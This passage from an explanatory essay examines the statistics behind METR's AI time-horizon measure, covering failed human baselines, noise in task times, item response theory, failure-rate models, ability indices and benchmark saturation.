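METR later put s at 0.78, and the first paper has an average of just under four successful attempts per HCAST task with baselines. With those values the factor is 1.25. For a task with one success the factor is 1, because any average of a single time is that time. If the longest tasks tend to have the fewest successes, arithmetic means would raise their time estimates less than those of other tasks and make the trend look slightly slower.

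### Counting failed attempts

Both averages leave out the two engineers who failed, although their 15 hours of work are evidence that the task takes a long time. Survival analysis uses this evidence by counting a failure after five hours as "longer than five hours". The method comes from medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends and researchers know only that they survived at least until then.

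The simplest version, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, tracks the share of people who have not yet finished:

| Time | People still working | What happens | Share not yet finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5 | one succeeds | 80% |
| 4 hours | 4 | one succeeds | 60% |
| 5 hours | 3 | one gives up | 60% |
| 8 hours | 2 | one succeeds | 30% |
| 10 hours | 1 | one fails | 30% |

Whenever someone succeeds, the share yet to succeed is multiplied by the fraction of people still working who did not succeed at that moment. The engineer who gave up at five hours drops out of the count without lowering the share. At eight hours, one of the two remaining engineers succeeds, so the share halves from 60% to 30%. This is the first time it falls below half, so the median time is eight hours, twice METR's figure.

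With so few people, this median can only fall on one of the three successful times. A smoother method assumes the bell curve described above and finds the median that makes all five results most probable. Each success contributes the probability density at its time, and each failure contributes the chance of needing longer than the time spent. If s is 0.78 and the median is four hours, an engineer has a 39% chance of needing more than five hours and a 12% chance of needing more than ten. With a median of 6.4 hours, these chances rise to 62% and 28%. The three successes become somewhat less probable, but the five results together are about twice as probable as with a four-hour median, and no other median makes them more probable.

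Whether 6.4 hours is a better estimate than four depends on why the two engineers failed. Survival analysis assumes that someone who stops at five hours had the same prospects of finishing from then on as the people still working. An engineer who gave up because the problem looked hopeless would probably have needed longer than the others, so even 6.4 hours may be too short. But the engineer who worked for ten hours may have had a sound repair after three and failed only because they overlooked one line of the instructions. METR leaves out failed attempts because people can fail for irrelevant reasons like this, though Kwa accepts that survival analysis would lengthen the recorded times.

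ErnestScribbler finds that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that would bring forecast dates forward by six to nine weeks. METR could narrow the range by sorting its failed attempts by whether the person got stuck, left for other work or submitted something with a small mistake. The first two kinds belong in a survival analysis, though it would still understate how long those people needed. For the third, the time of submission may be close to the true time, and treating it as a lower bound pushes the task's estimated time too high.

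### Tasks with estimated times

If nobody completes a task, there are no successful times to average. Survival analysis can't supply a figure either, because when every attempt has failed, a longer median always fits the data better, without limit. According to METR's March 2026 review of its modelling assumptions, a METR researcher then estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. METR does the same for tasks that nobody tried. According to METR's chart page, some task times also come from quality-assurance tests, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions.

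In TH1.1, 29% of the human times are estimates, and these are concentrated among the long tasks that matter most for the newest models. Estimates cover 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only about a fifth of the shorter tasks. Expanding the suite reduced the share of these long tasks with measured times from 43% in TH1 (six of 14, by METR's count) to 16%.

Cost is an obstacle. Paying three people $80 an hour for a task that takes each of them 40 hours costs $9,600 before bonuses, and METR also has to pay for failed attempts.

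Some evidence suggests that the estimated times are informative. In a LessWrong discussion of the first paper, chelsea 1 reports that human time accounts for 48% of the variation in how difficult HCAST's 97 tasks are for models, but only 41% without the 21 tasks that have estimated times. If the estimates were mostly noise, removing them should have improved the prediction. The comparison is not a clean test, because removing long tasks narrows the range of lengths, which weakens a correlation by itself. A researcher who estimates a task's length may also partly be judging how hard it would be for an AI model.

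The tasks in TH2 are longer still. Kinniment and colleagues cover its human times in an appendix on "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining", which suggests that the newest horizons also rest partly on judgment. For these horizons, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. If some estimates for 40-hour tasks are double the true time and others are half, the errors largely cancel in the fit, but if all the estimates are too long, the newest horizons are too long as well.

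### How far off the recorded times are

Alexander Barry measured the noise in human baselines and time estimates for METR's review. Barry treated each successful baseline attempt as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and used tasks with several successes to measure how much that factor varies. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, which for a four-hour task means between 80 minutes and 12 hours. To measure the noise in estimates, Barry used tasks that were estimated first and then successfully baselined. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

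The geometric mean of four successful attempts has half the random error of a single attempt, and 80% of such means fall within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length. A task with only one estimate has no averaging to reduce its error. On these figures, one successful baseline gives almost as much information as two independent estimates.

The estimates for the longest tasks could be less accurate than this. In an online comment, Barry recalled hearing that for some tasks only 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the baseliners' average. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 80% of those estimates would be within a factor of a little over five. Estimates can also be checked this way only for tasks that someone has completed, and METR relies on estimates partly because nobody completed some of the tasks.

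Random errors make many of the longest recorded times too long. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that truly take four hours and ten that truly take 16, and all 40 recorded times are estimates. With errors of the size in METR's review, about 9% of the four-hour tasks (roughly three) and half of the 16-hour tasks (five) would be recorded at 16 hours or more. So about three of those eight tasks actually take four hours. Only about one 16-hour task would be recorded at four hours or less, because the suite has fewer long tasks.

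A strong model that solves the three mislabelled tasks gets credit for work four times as long as what it did. A weak model fails at them either way, so its horizon barely changes. Noise in the recorded times also lowers 80% horizons. When a long task has a short recorded time, models fail at a task that looks easy, which flattens the fitted curve.

METR's check, which capped all human times at eight hours, catches only part of this problem. It doesn't correct a two-hour task recorded as six hours, for example, because six hours is under the cap. Some models still had horizons above eight hours with the cap in place, so human times above eight hours can't fully explain the long horizons.

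### Adding noise in order to remove it

METR can't remove the noise from its recorded times, so its review uses SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate") to estimate what the horizons would be with exact human times. SIMEX adds more noise to the recorded times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to zero noise.

In the first step, Barry multiplied each human time, except those for the very short SWAA tasks, by a random factor and refitted the success curve. The factors varied most for estimated times and least for tasks with many successful baselines, in line with the noise already in each. Barry repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels, written as λ. At λ = 0 the data are as METR recorded them, and at λ = 1 the added noise equals the original noise.

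In the second step, Barry fitted a curve to the results:

(horizon with added noise) / (recorded horizon) = e^(bλ)

If b is positive, noise lengthens the horizon. Setting λ to −1 removes as much noise as the data originally contained, so the corrected horizon is the recorded horizon multiplied by e^(−b).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction reduces the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% cut. This corresponds to a b of about 0.45, meaning that adding as much noise as the data already had lengthened the horizon by 57% on average. In 95% of the individual results, the effect was between no change and a 150% increase. If the noise already in the data had an effect at the bottom of that range, no correction would be needed; at the top, the right correction would be a 60% cut.

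METR estimates that the correction shortens the horizon from the standard logistic curve by 25 to 40%. The lower end comes from private tasks alone, where the horizon falls from 7 hours 11 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Other curves give corrected horizons of roughly seven to eight hours on the full suite, so the choice of curve matters less after the correction than before it.

The extrapolation is the weak part of the method because all the data come from noise levels of zero and above, but the curve has to be extended to −1 to get the answer. A different formula for the curve could give a different answer there. Barry warns against relying too heavily on the exact numbers.

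If the correction is even roughly right, it changes the recent trend, because noise did not substantially affect 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 3.9 months. With the corrected figure for Opus 4.6, it doubled every 5.2 months. This comparison uses only two models, and a line fitted to all the models from that period would probably change less.

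### Two ways of handling uncertain times

ErnestScribbler and METR's review find similar disagreement between people, with typical spreads of a factor of 2.3 and about 2.2 respectively. Doubling times change by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but the review finds that noise may inflate the best model's horizon by half or more.

The review tries to correct a bias that pushes the strongest models' horizons in one direction, while ErnestScribbler measures how much less certain the horizons and doubling times become when errors in the human times are included. If the sources of error are independent, their variances add, and the 14% widening of the horizons' intervals means that the uncertainty from human times is a little over half as large as the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and runs. The uncertainty from human times isn't larger because opposite mistakes on different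 tasks often offset each other.

Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. ErnestScribbler's 2.3-fold shift in horizons is best read as a stress test of what would happen if METR's baseliners as a group differed from the typical professional as much as individual baseliners usually differ from each other.

The findings are more consistent than they first appear. A 36% cut to the newest horizon removes about two thirds of a doubling. Horizons doubled about 14 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so the cut changes the average pace since 2019 by less than 5%, well within ErnestScribbler's 10%. But there were only 2.6 doublings between o3 and Opus 4.6, and the same cut removes a quarter of them.

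The two analyses' assumptions differ mainly on failed attempts. The review leaves them out and lists them among the changes it could not make, while ErnestScribbler includes them and finds an increase of 28 to 47%. Applying both corrections to Opus 4.6 would put its horizon somewhere between 23% shorter and 10% longer than METR's figure. This estimate is rough because both corrections change the times of some of the same tasks. Models from before Opus 4.5 have almost no noise correction to offset the increase, so their horizons would rise relative to those of the newest models. Using both corrections would therefore probably make recent progress look slower, even though they nearly cancel for the newest model. Neither analysis accounts for the possibility that stronger baseliners did the harder tasks.

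### Comparing models with people's success rates

Researchers can also use the human baseliners' failed attempts to compare models with people. METR's 50% threshold isn't tied to how often people succeed. A logistic curve fitted to the baseliners' successes and failures crosses 50% at 98 minutes, which is their time horizon by METR's definition. GPT-5's is 137 minutes.

A task can have a human time of two hours even if more than half the people who try it fail, because the two hours are the average for those who succeeded. The success rate also counts those who gave up or submitted a faulty solution. In the invented example, the human time is four hours and the success rate is 60%.

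One proposal replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the baseliners' own success rate, so that a model's horizon is the task length at which its success curve crosses theirs. GPT-5 succeeds more often than the baseliners on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The curves cross at 269 minutes, so GPT-5's human-relative horizon is about four and a half hours. For predicting when AI will match people, this definition has an advantage over a fixed 50%. Extending the baseliners' curve to one-month tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, and it seems hard to justify requiring a model to reach 50% on such tasks to count as equal to a person.

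On this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months on METR's measure over the same period. The resulting horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years of uninterrupted work.

That number comes from dividing by a difference close to zero. Write the log odds of success on a task of d minutes as a − b·log₂(d), where a is the log odds on a one-minute task and b is the amount lost with each doubling of length. If the model has values a₁ and b₁ and the baseliners a₂ and b₂, the curves cross after

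(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂) doublings

from one minute. The top of the fraction is the model's lead on a one-minute task, and the bottom is how much of that lead it loses with each doubling. For Opus 4.5, b is about 0.40, and for the baseliners it is about 0.38. The model loses only 0.02 of its lead per doubling, so the curves are almost parallel and take nearly 39 doublings to meet. At that length, both curves predict only a few successes in a million attempts.

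Only the difference in slope changes in the table. The lead on one-minute tasks stays at about 0.77, the value implied by the published result and these rounded slopes.

| Difference in slope | Length at which the curves cross |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 444 billion minutes |
| 0.03 | 58 million minutes (about 110 years) |
| 0.04 | 670,000 minutes (about 15 months) |
| 0.06 | 7,600 minutes (127 hours) |
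| 0.10 | 210 minutes (3.5 hours) |

Changing the slope by a few hundredths changes the horizon from millions of years to a few hours. A handful of baseliners who gave up on long tasks, or stayed with them, could easily shift the slope that much. If the slopes were equal, the model would stay ahead of the baseliners at every task length and have no finite horizon.

The baseliners' poor incentives add to the problem. The fitted curve gives them a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If we assume that well-motivated people would succeed half the time, their curve becomes much flatter and the horizon for Opus 4.5 falls by a factor of 12 billion, to 35.9 minutes. That would put it slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 39.4 minutes, whereas with the actual baselines it is far ahead of the OpenAI model's human-relative horizon of 440 minutes.

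Comparing success rates at a fixed task length avoids the division. For 16-hour tasks, the fitted curves put the success rate at about 16% for GPT-5, 22% for the baseliners and about a third for Opus 4.5. If people would actually succeed half the time, Opus 4.5 would be 17 percentage points behind them instead of 11 ahead. That is still a large change, and only better baselines on long tasks can show which comparison is right.

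## Whether human time tracks difficulty for an AI model

Even if METR knew exactly how long every task takes people, its time horizons would still depend on the assumption that tasks of the same length are equally hard for AI models and that longer tasks are harder. A task's difficulty for models can be estimated from how often they fail at it, and a model's ability from which tasks it completes. METR's success curve expresses ability as the horizon h, but uses human time in place of difficulty for models.

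When METR introduced the measure, it described human time as strongly predictive of whether a model succeeds. A relationship that is strong overall can still be weak over part of the range, which would affect what a doubling on the chart means. Many tasks can also be much harder or easier for a model than their length suggests, which would mainly affect horizons at success rates other than 50%.

### Ability and difficulty on an exam

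Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, explains item response theory with a math exam that has 50 questions and 200 students. The share of correct answers is a poor measure of ability if students sit different papers, because 60% on a hard paper may be worth more than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the whole table of right and wrong answers:

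p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a student of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Fitting means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table most probable, so a question counts as hard when even students who do well elsewhere get it wrong.

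The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding five to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slope a. METR gets a scale in hours by replacing the difficulty b with the logarithm of human time. It also lets the slope vary by AI model, whereas exam statisticians usually let it vary by question.

### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

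Nguyen and Fithian checked whether difficulty really rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and fitted

p = σ(α − β·f(log t))

Here α is a model's ability, β is a single slope for all models, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and allowed it to rise at different rates but never fall. All 26 models share the same f. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, but this didn't improve its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian say this was probably because the splines were separate.

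Their second version also gives each task its own difficulty, equal to f(log t) plus one random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. It accounts for the fact that a model's repeated runs on the same task tend to end the same way. In 83% of cases, all runs succeeded or all failed, while the straight-line model with independent runs predicts about 60%. Six runs on one task therefore provide much weaker evidence than one run on each of six tasks.

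A more flexible curve will nearly always fit existing data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested the predictions on tasks left out of the fit. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Keeping each family in a single group prevents near-copies of a task from appearing in both sets, which would make the prediction too easy. One of their four scores is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, so lower is better. A prediction of 70% scores 0.09 if the model succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. Both new versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures, which combine the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks.

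The improvement comes largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models the old and new curves are nearly the same. The correction therefore mainly affects the middle of METR's chart and barely changes its recent end.

For those mid-range models, difficulty barely rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere the relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose one point of difficulty halves the odds of success, and each doubling of human time adds one point outside the flat stretch but only 0.2 points inside it. The invented numbers give:

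| Growth in horizon | Doublings | Ability needed | Odds of success on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 3.3 | 0.7 points | 1.6 times as high |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 points | 10 times as high |

If ability rose by one point every seven months, the horizon would go from 3 to 30 minutes in less than five months and then take almost two years to reach five hours. Both steps cover the same distance on METR's chart, but the first requires a much smaller gain in ability.

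Nguyen and Fithian still consider human time a good predictor of difficulty across the whole suite. Their benchmark is a straight line on which human time accounts for half of the variation in difficulty. The fitted curve compares well with that line overall but falls short of it for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes.

### Why METR's chart survives the correction

One would expect the flat stretch to put a visible kink in METR's trend, but Nguyen and Fithian found something odder. They took the ability scores α from their second version, which are not in hours at all, and converted them with the formula

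2^(u + vα) minutes

They chose the constants u and v to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible, which gave an R² of 0.996 on the logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation of the horizons is three doublings, the typical error is about 14%. The converted scores lie closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do.

The explanation lies in how the two methods turn ability into human time. With a straight line, the logarithm of the horizon is α/β. With a curved f, it is the human time whose difficulty equals α/β, or

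f⁻¹(α/β)

A model's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch covers only part of it, so forcing a straight line through that stretch hardly changes α/β. But it changes the conversion back to human time a lot, because where f is flat, a small difference in ability corresponds to a large difference in minutes. METR's method leaves out the curved conversion, so it plots something very close to ability on an axis labelled in hours.

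The steady rise on METR's chart does not depend on getting f exactly right. But f does matter if a reader takes GPT-4's four minutes literally, as the length of task it completes half the time. For some of the models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if f is curved, METR's figures are useful measures of ability but not, strictly, time horizons.

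The coincidence would disappear if f were further from straight, and tasks longer than the current ones may not follow the same line. If f were flat over those tasks, horizons would rise sharply without much improvement in the models, and if it were steep, horizons would grow slowly even as ability kept rising.

### Tasks of equal length that are not equally hard

Nguyen and Fithian's curve gives the average difficulty of tasks at each length, but individual tasks vary widely around that average. In Moss's analysis, which also assigns each task its own difficulty, a sizable share of tasks are as hard as typical tasks that take people 22 times as long.

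This scatter has little effect on the horizon at a 50% success rate, because the easy tasks offset the hard ones, but at 80% they cannot. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of two hours on tasks of typical difficulty, and β is 2, so each doubling of difficulty in human time cuts the odds of success to a quarter. Its odds on a typical one-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%. Now suppose that a third of one-hour tasks are as hard as typical 7.5-minute tasks, and another third are as hard as typical eight-hour tasks.

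| One-hour tasks | As hard as a typical task of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy third | 7.5 minutes | 99.6% |
| Typical third | 1 hour | 80% |
| Hard third | 8 hours | 6% |
| All | | 62% |

The model completes a typical one-hour task 80% of the time but a randomly drawn one only 62% of the time, because easy tasks can add at most 20 percentage points to the typical rate, while hard ones subtract 74. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour for typical tasks but about 18 minutes for randomly drawn ones. Moss calls these the "typical" and "marginal" horizons. The 50% horizon is two hours by both definitions, because the success rates for easy, typical and hard tasks of that length are 98.5%, 50% and 1.5%, which average 50%.

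The horizon for a random task is more useful to someone who knows only how long a job takes people. Someone who can also tell that the job is unusually easy or hard for AI models needs neither horizon.

### Are METR's 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss originally argued that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and so overstate what models can do on randomly chosen ones by roughly a factor of ten. METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 minutes, while Moss's model gives 21 minutes for a typical task and 48 seconds for a random one.

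Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, rather than calculating a typical difficulty for each length, so the fitted slope already reflects the scatter in difficulty. In the invented example, individual tasks have a β of 2, but a logistic curve through the average success rates of 50% at two hours and 62% at one hour has a β of only about 0.7. This curve crosses 80% at about 17 minutes, close to the correct 18 minutes for random tasks, even though the fit has no term for scatter.

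Kwa also compared 80% horizons for a recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's were about 110 minutes for a typical task and five for a random one, while METR's was 42. Kwa thinks the correct figure for random tasks should be higher than METR's, because noise in the human times also flattens METR's curve. Removing that noise would raise the 80% horizon. Removing the real differences in difficulty would raise it further, to the figure for typical tasks, but a forecast for random tasks should include those differences.

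Alexander Barry agreed with Moss that the random-task definition is the right one and had used it in his own Bayesian model. For recent AI models, his 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. Barry guessed that the difference arose because the two statistical models treat estimated human times differently. Moss measured scatter across all tasks, which doesn't distinguish a bad estimate of a task's length from a task that is unusually hard for AI. Barry treated tasks with timed baselines separately and defined the horizon only for them.

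Moss then withdrew the statement that METR's figures describe typical tasks, but still argued that they don't clearly match either definition, because METR does not explicitly average over the scatter. Moss also conceded that estimating the random-task horizon properly requires a model of the baseline times, and that the answer depends heavily on prior assumptions when using the public data.

The original claim of a tenfold overstatement looks wrong. The success rate on random tasks of a given length can be calculated without a model of difficulty, because it is the average result on tasks of that length. When METR introduced the time-horizon measure, it reported that the models of the time succeeded on almost all tasks that take people less than four minutes. That result is hard to reconcile with a 48-second horizon at 80% success for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of those models.

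Even if Moss's figures were right, the estimates would mostly be wrong about the length of the horizon rather than its growth rate. The gap between 110 minutes and five minutes is about 4.5 doublings, or 19 months at Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. With steady exponential growth, one of several growth paths in the analysis, the 80% horizon reaches one month of work in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030 for random ones.

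### A constant failure rate

The relationship between 50% and 80% horizons also bears on why models fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

p = 2^(−t/h)

If a long task were a series of short ones, and failing any of them meant failing the whole task, the 50% horizon h would be the model's half-life. A model with a 50% chance of completing a task of length h would have a 25% chance of completing one of length 2h.

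The formula has one adjustable number per model, while METR's logistic curve has two. Ord found that both fit the first paper's data about equally well, though without a formal statistical comparison. They are nearly the same close to the horizon and differ most on much longer tasks:

| Task length | Half-life model | Logistic curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the horizon | 71% | 67% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 33% |
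| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 11% |

METR's published figures can also be used to test the half-life model, under which the 80% horizon should always be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Ord considered the measured ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise. The ratios for later AI models are further from 0.32. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for o3 and GPT-5 at both success rates. For Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra gives a 50% horizon of about five hours and Kwa gives an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, a ratio of about 0.14.

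| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | 42 minutes | 0.14 |

All four ratios are below the prediction, but the downward drift is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicts new tasks better than separate slopes do on nearly all of their measures. With a single slope and METR's straight line, the ratio would be the same for every model. METR also published these 80% horizons before it corrected its regularization in March 2026.

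The lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, the longer people who need reliable systems must wait. At a ratio of 0.32, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 1.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or about six months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. At 0.14, the lag is 2.8 doublings, or about ten months. The half-life model predicts a 99% horizon one-seventieth as long as the 50% horizon, but almost no data exist to check this.

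People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord notes that METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still succeeded more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate would predict about 0.4%. This may be because people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes, but the result could also come from combining people of different ability in one curve.

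### What success curves can show about failures within a task

The same ambiguity affects the curves for AI models, as Ord points out in a footnote. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the rest. It completes 25% of the one-hour tasks in the harder half and 84% of those in the easier half, an average of 55%. At four hours the rates are 0.4% and 50%, an average of 25%. If the model had a single constant failure rate, 55% at one hour would fall to 9% at four hours. Someone who saw only the averages might therefore think the model becomes more reliable as it works. But its failure rate on each task is constant, and the average is higher than 9% because the model still completes half of the easier four-hour tasks.

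Ord later abandoned the half-life hypothesis. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes a 2026 essay in which Ord concludes that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". That conclusion followed fits of the Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k to the half-life model. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls during the task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The fits gave k values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

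Zhao proves that such fits cannot establish a falling rate. Any logistic success curve with a β of 1 or less can arise from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. More generally, if tasks differ in difficulty by a random factor unrelated to their length, any k of at least β can produce the same curve. A curve with a β of 0.8 is equally compatible with a failure rate that falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2).

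A β of 1 corresponds to an 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. By that test, the published ratios for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 leave all three possibilities open. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a quarter, is at the threshold for ruling out a falling rate. But Zhao's fits to METR's first data release put β at 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, which would mean a rising rate under the same assumptions. Small changes in the fit can therefore change the conclusion, and Zhao gives no interval for β.

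Repeated runs of the same task contain the missing information. At the 50% horizon of a curve with a β of 0.8, two runs would both succeed 33% of the time if k were 0.8, 36% if k were 1 and 43% if k were 2. To produce the same curve with a higher k, tasks must differ more in difficulty, so a model that has solved a task once is more likely to solve it again. Mathematically, the chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length

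2^(1/k) × t

Zhao applied this to METR's individual runs. None of the main analyses found a falling failure rate for any model. Pairs of runs from different batches suggested a rising rate for all five leading models in the TH1 data and for three of the five that could be tested in TH1.1. But this evidence is fragile, because when Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models in TH1.1 showed a clear rise.

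k describes what happens during a task only if the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. METR's data usually cannot be used to test this, because they record only whether a run succeeded at the end. Zhao tested it on chains of simple arithmetic, where a 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step one. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. In a similar test with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the problem had 96 steps instead of 48. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

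Both models are small, and arithmetic chains are very different from agent work. But the experiments show that the same steps can be harder when they are part of a longer task. Success may therefore fall on longer tasks because errors accumulate or because the steps themselves become harder, and METR's chart looks the same in both cases. Using the half-life formula to predict success on much longer tasks is therefore risky. Evaluators could help distinguish the two explanations by recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, on tasks with comparable beginnings.

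### Measuring ability without human times

If METR's chart already plots something close to ability, an evaluator could skip the human times. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks to give each model one score on a single scale. It treats each benchmark somewhat like an exam question, with a difficulty and a slope. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. METR's November 2026 update also uses an index, the MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues explain how they model it in an appendix.

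Such an index takes less work to extend, because nobody has to spend weeks timing engineers on long tasks. It can include benchmarks that have no human times and models that METR never ran. Errors in estimates of human time don't affect the score. It also remains usable where human time poorly predicts a model's success, as with questions about videos.

An index score of, say, 150 does not, however, correspond to any amount of work. To predict when models will complete a month-long project, forecasters have to convert scores into hours, usually by fitting a line that relates index scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google relies on such a conversion. Converting scores this way brings back the errors in METR's human times and requires assuming that the line continues beyond the models used to fit it.

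An index also does not establish how far apart two AI models are. Within the statistical model, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores may only rank models. A small gain on a benchmark can correspond to a large gain in what a model can do in practice, or the reverse. If scores only rank models, an index can show that one model is better than another but not whether progress is speeding up.

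*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example of how much the spacing can matter. Zhu built an ability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and used it to measure how fast the price of AI services falls when quality is held constant. The main estimate was a decline of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (agreement was 0.998), but it changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original figure. This is equivalent to a slope error, and checking the rankings alone would have missed it.

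The same concern applies to claims of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) refers to an ability index called AECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This figure measures an acceleration in ability only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. If recent points represented about half as much, ability would have improved at a roughly constant pace.

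Evaluators learn more from an index and a time horizon calculated from the same runs than from either alone. If the horizon speeds up while the index rises steadily, the cause is probably errors in the human times or a range where tasks take humans longer but are barely harder for the model. If both speed up at the same date, errors in the human times are an unlikely cause, though the choice of tasks could still be one.

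## Estimates close to the longest tasks in the suite

Neither an ability index nor a time horizon can distinguish between two models that pass nearly every task. METR needs shorter tasks that a model mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails to estimate its 50% horizon. By early 2026, METR was running out of long tasks that models mostly failed. TH1.1 has no task over 30 hours, and METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

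A suite in this state is saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares METR's chart with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, and they can't go much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. On a chart, saturated MMLU scores form a flat line. A time horizon has no maximum, so METR's estimates can keep rising on a saturated suite, but they become much less certain.

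### Measuring from one side only

Rearranging the formula for the success curve gives the horizon h from the success rate p on tasks of length t:

h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours. The horizon then depends on the success rate at that length and on the slope β:

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11 hours | 8 hours |
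| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 60% | 24 hours | 31 hours |
| 80% | 64 hours | 161 hours |
| 90% | 144 hours | 623 hours |

The slope doesn't affect the estimated horizon of a model that passes 50% of the longest tasks. For a model that passes 80% of them, the choice of slope changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5. With the shallower slope, passing 90% instead of 80% nearly quadruples the estimate. METR has to estimate the slope from tasks of 16 hours or less, then assume that success keeps falling at the same rate on longer tasks outside the suite.

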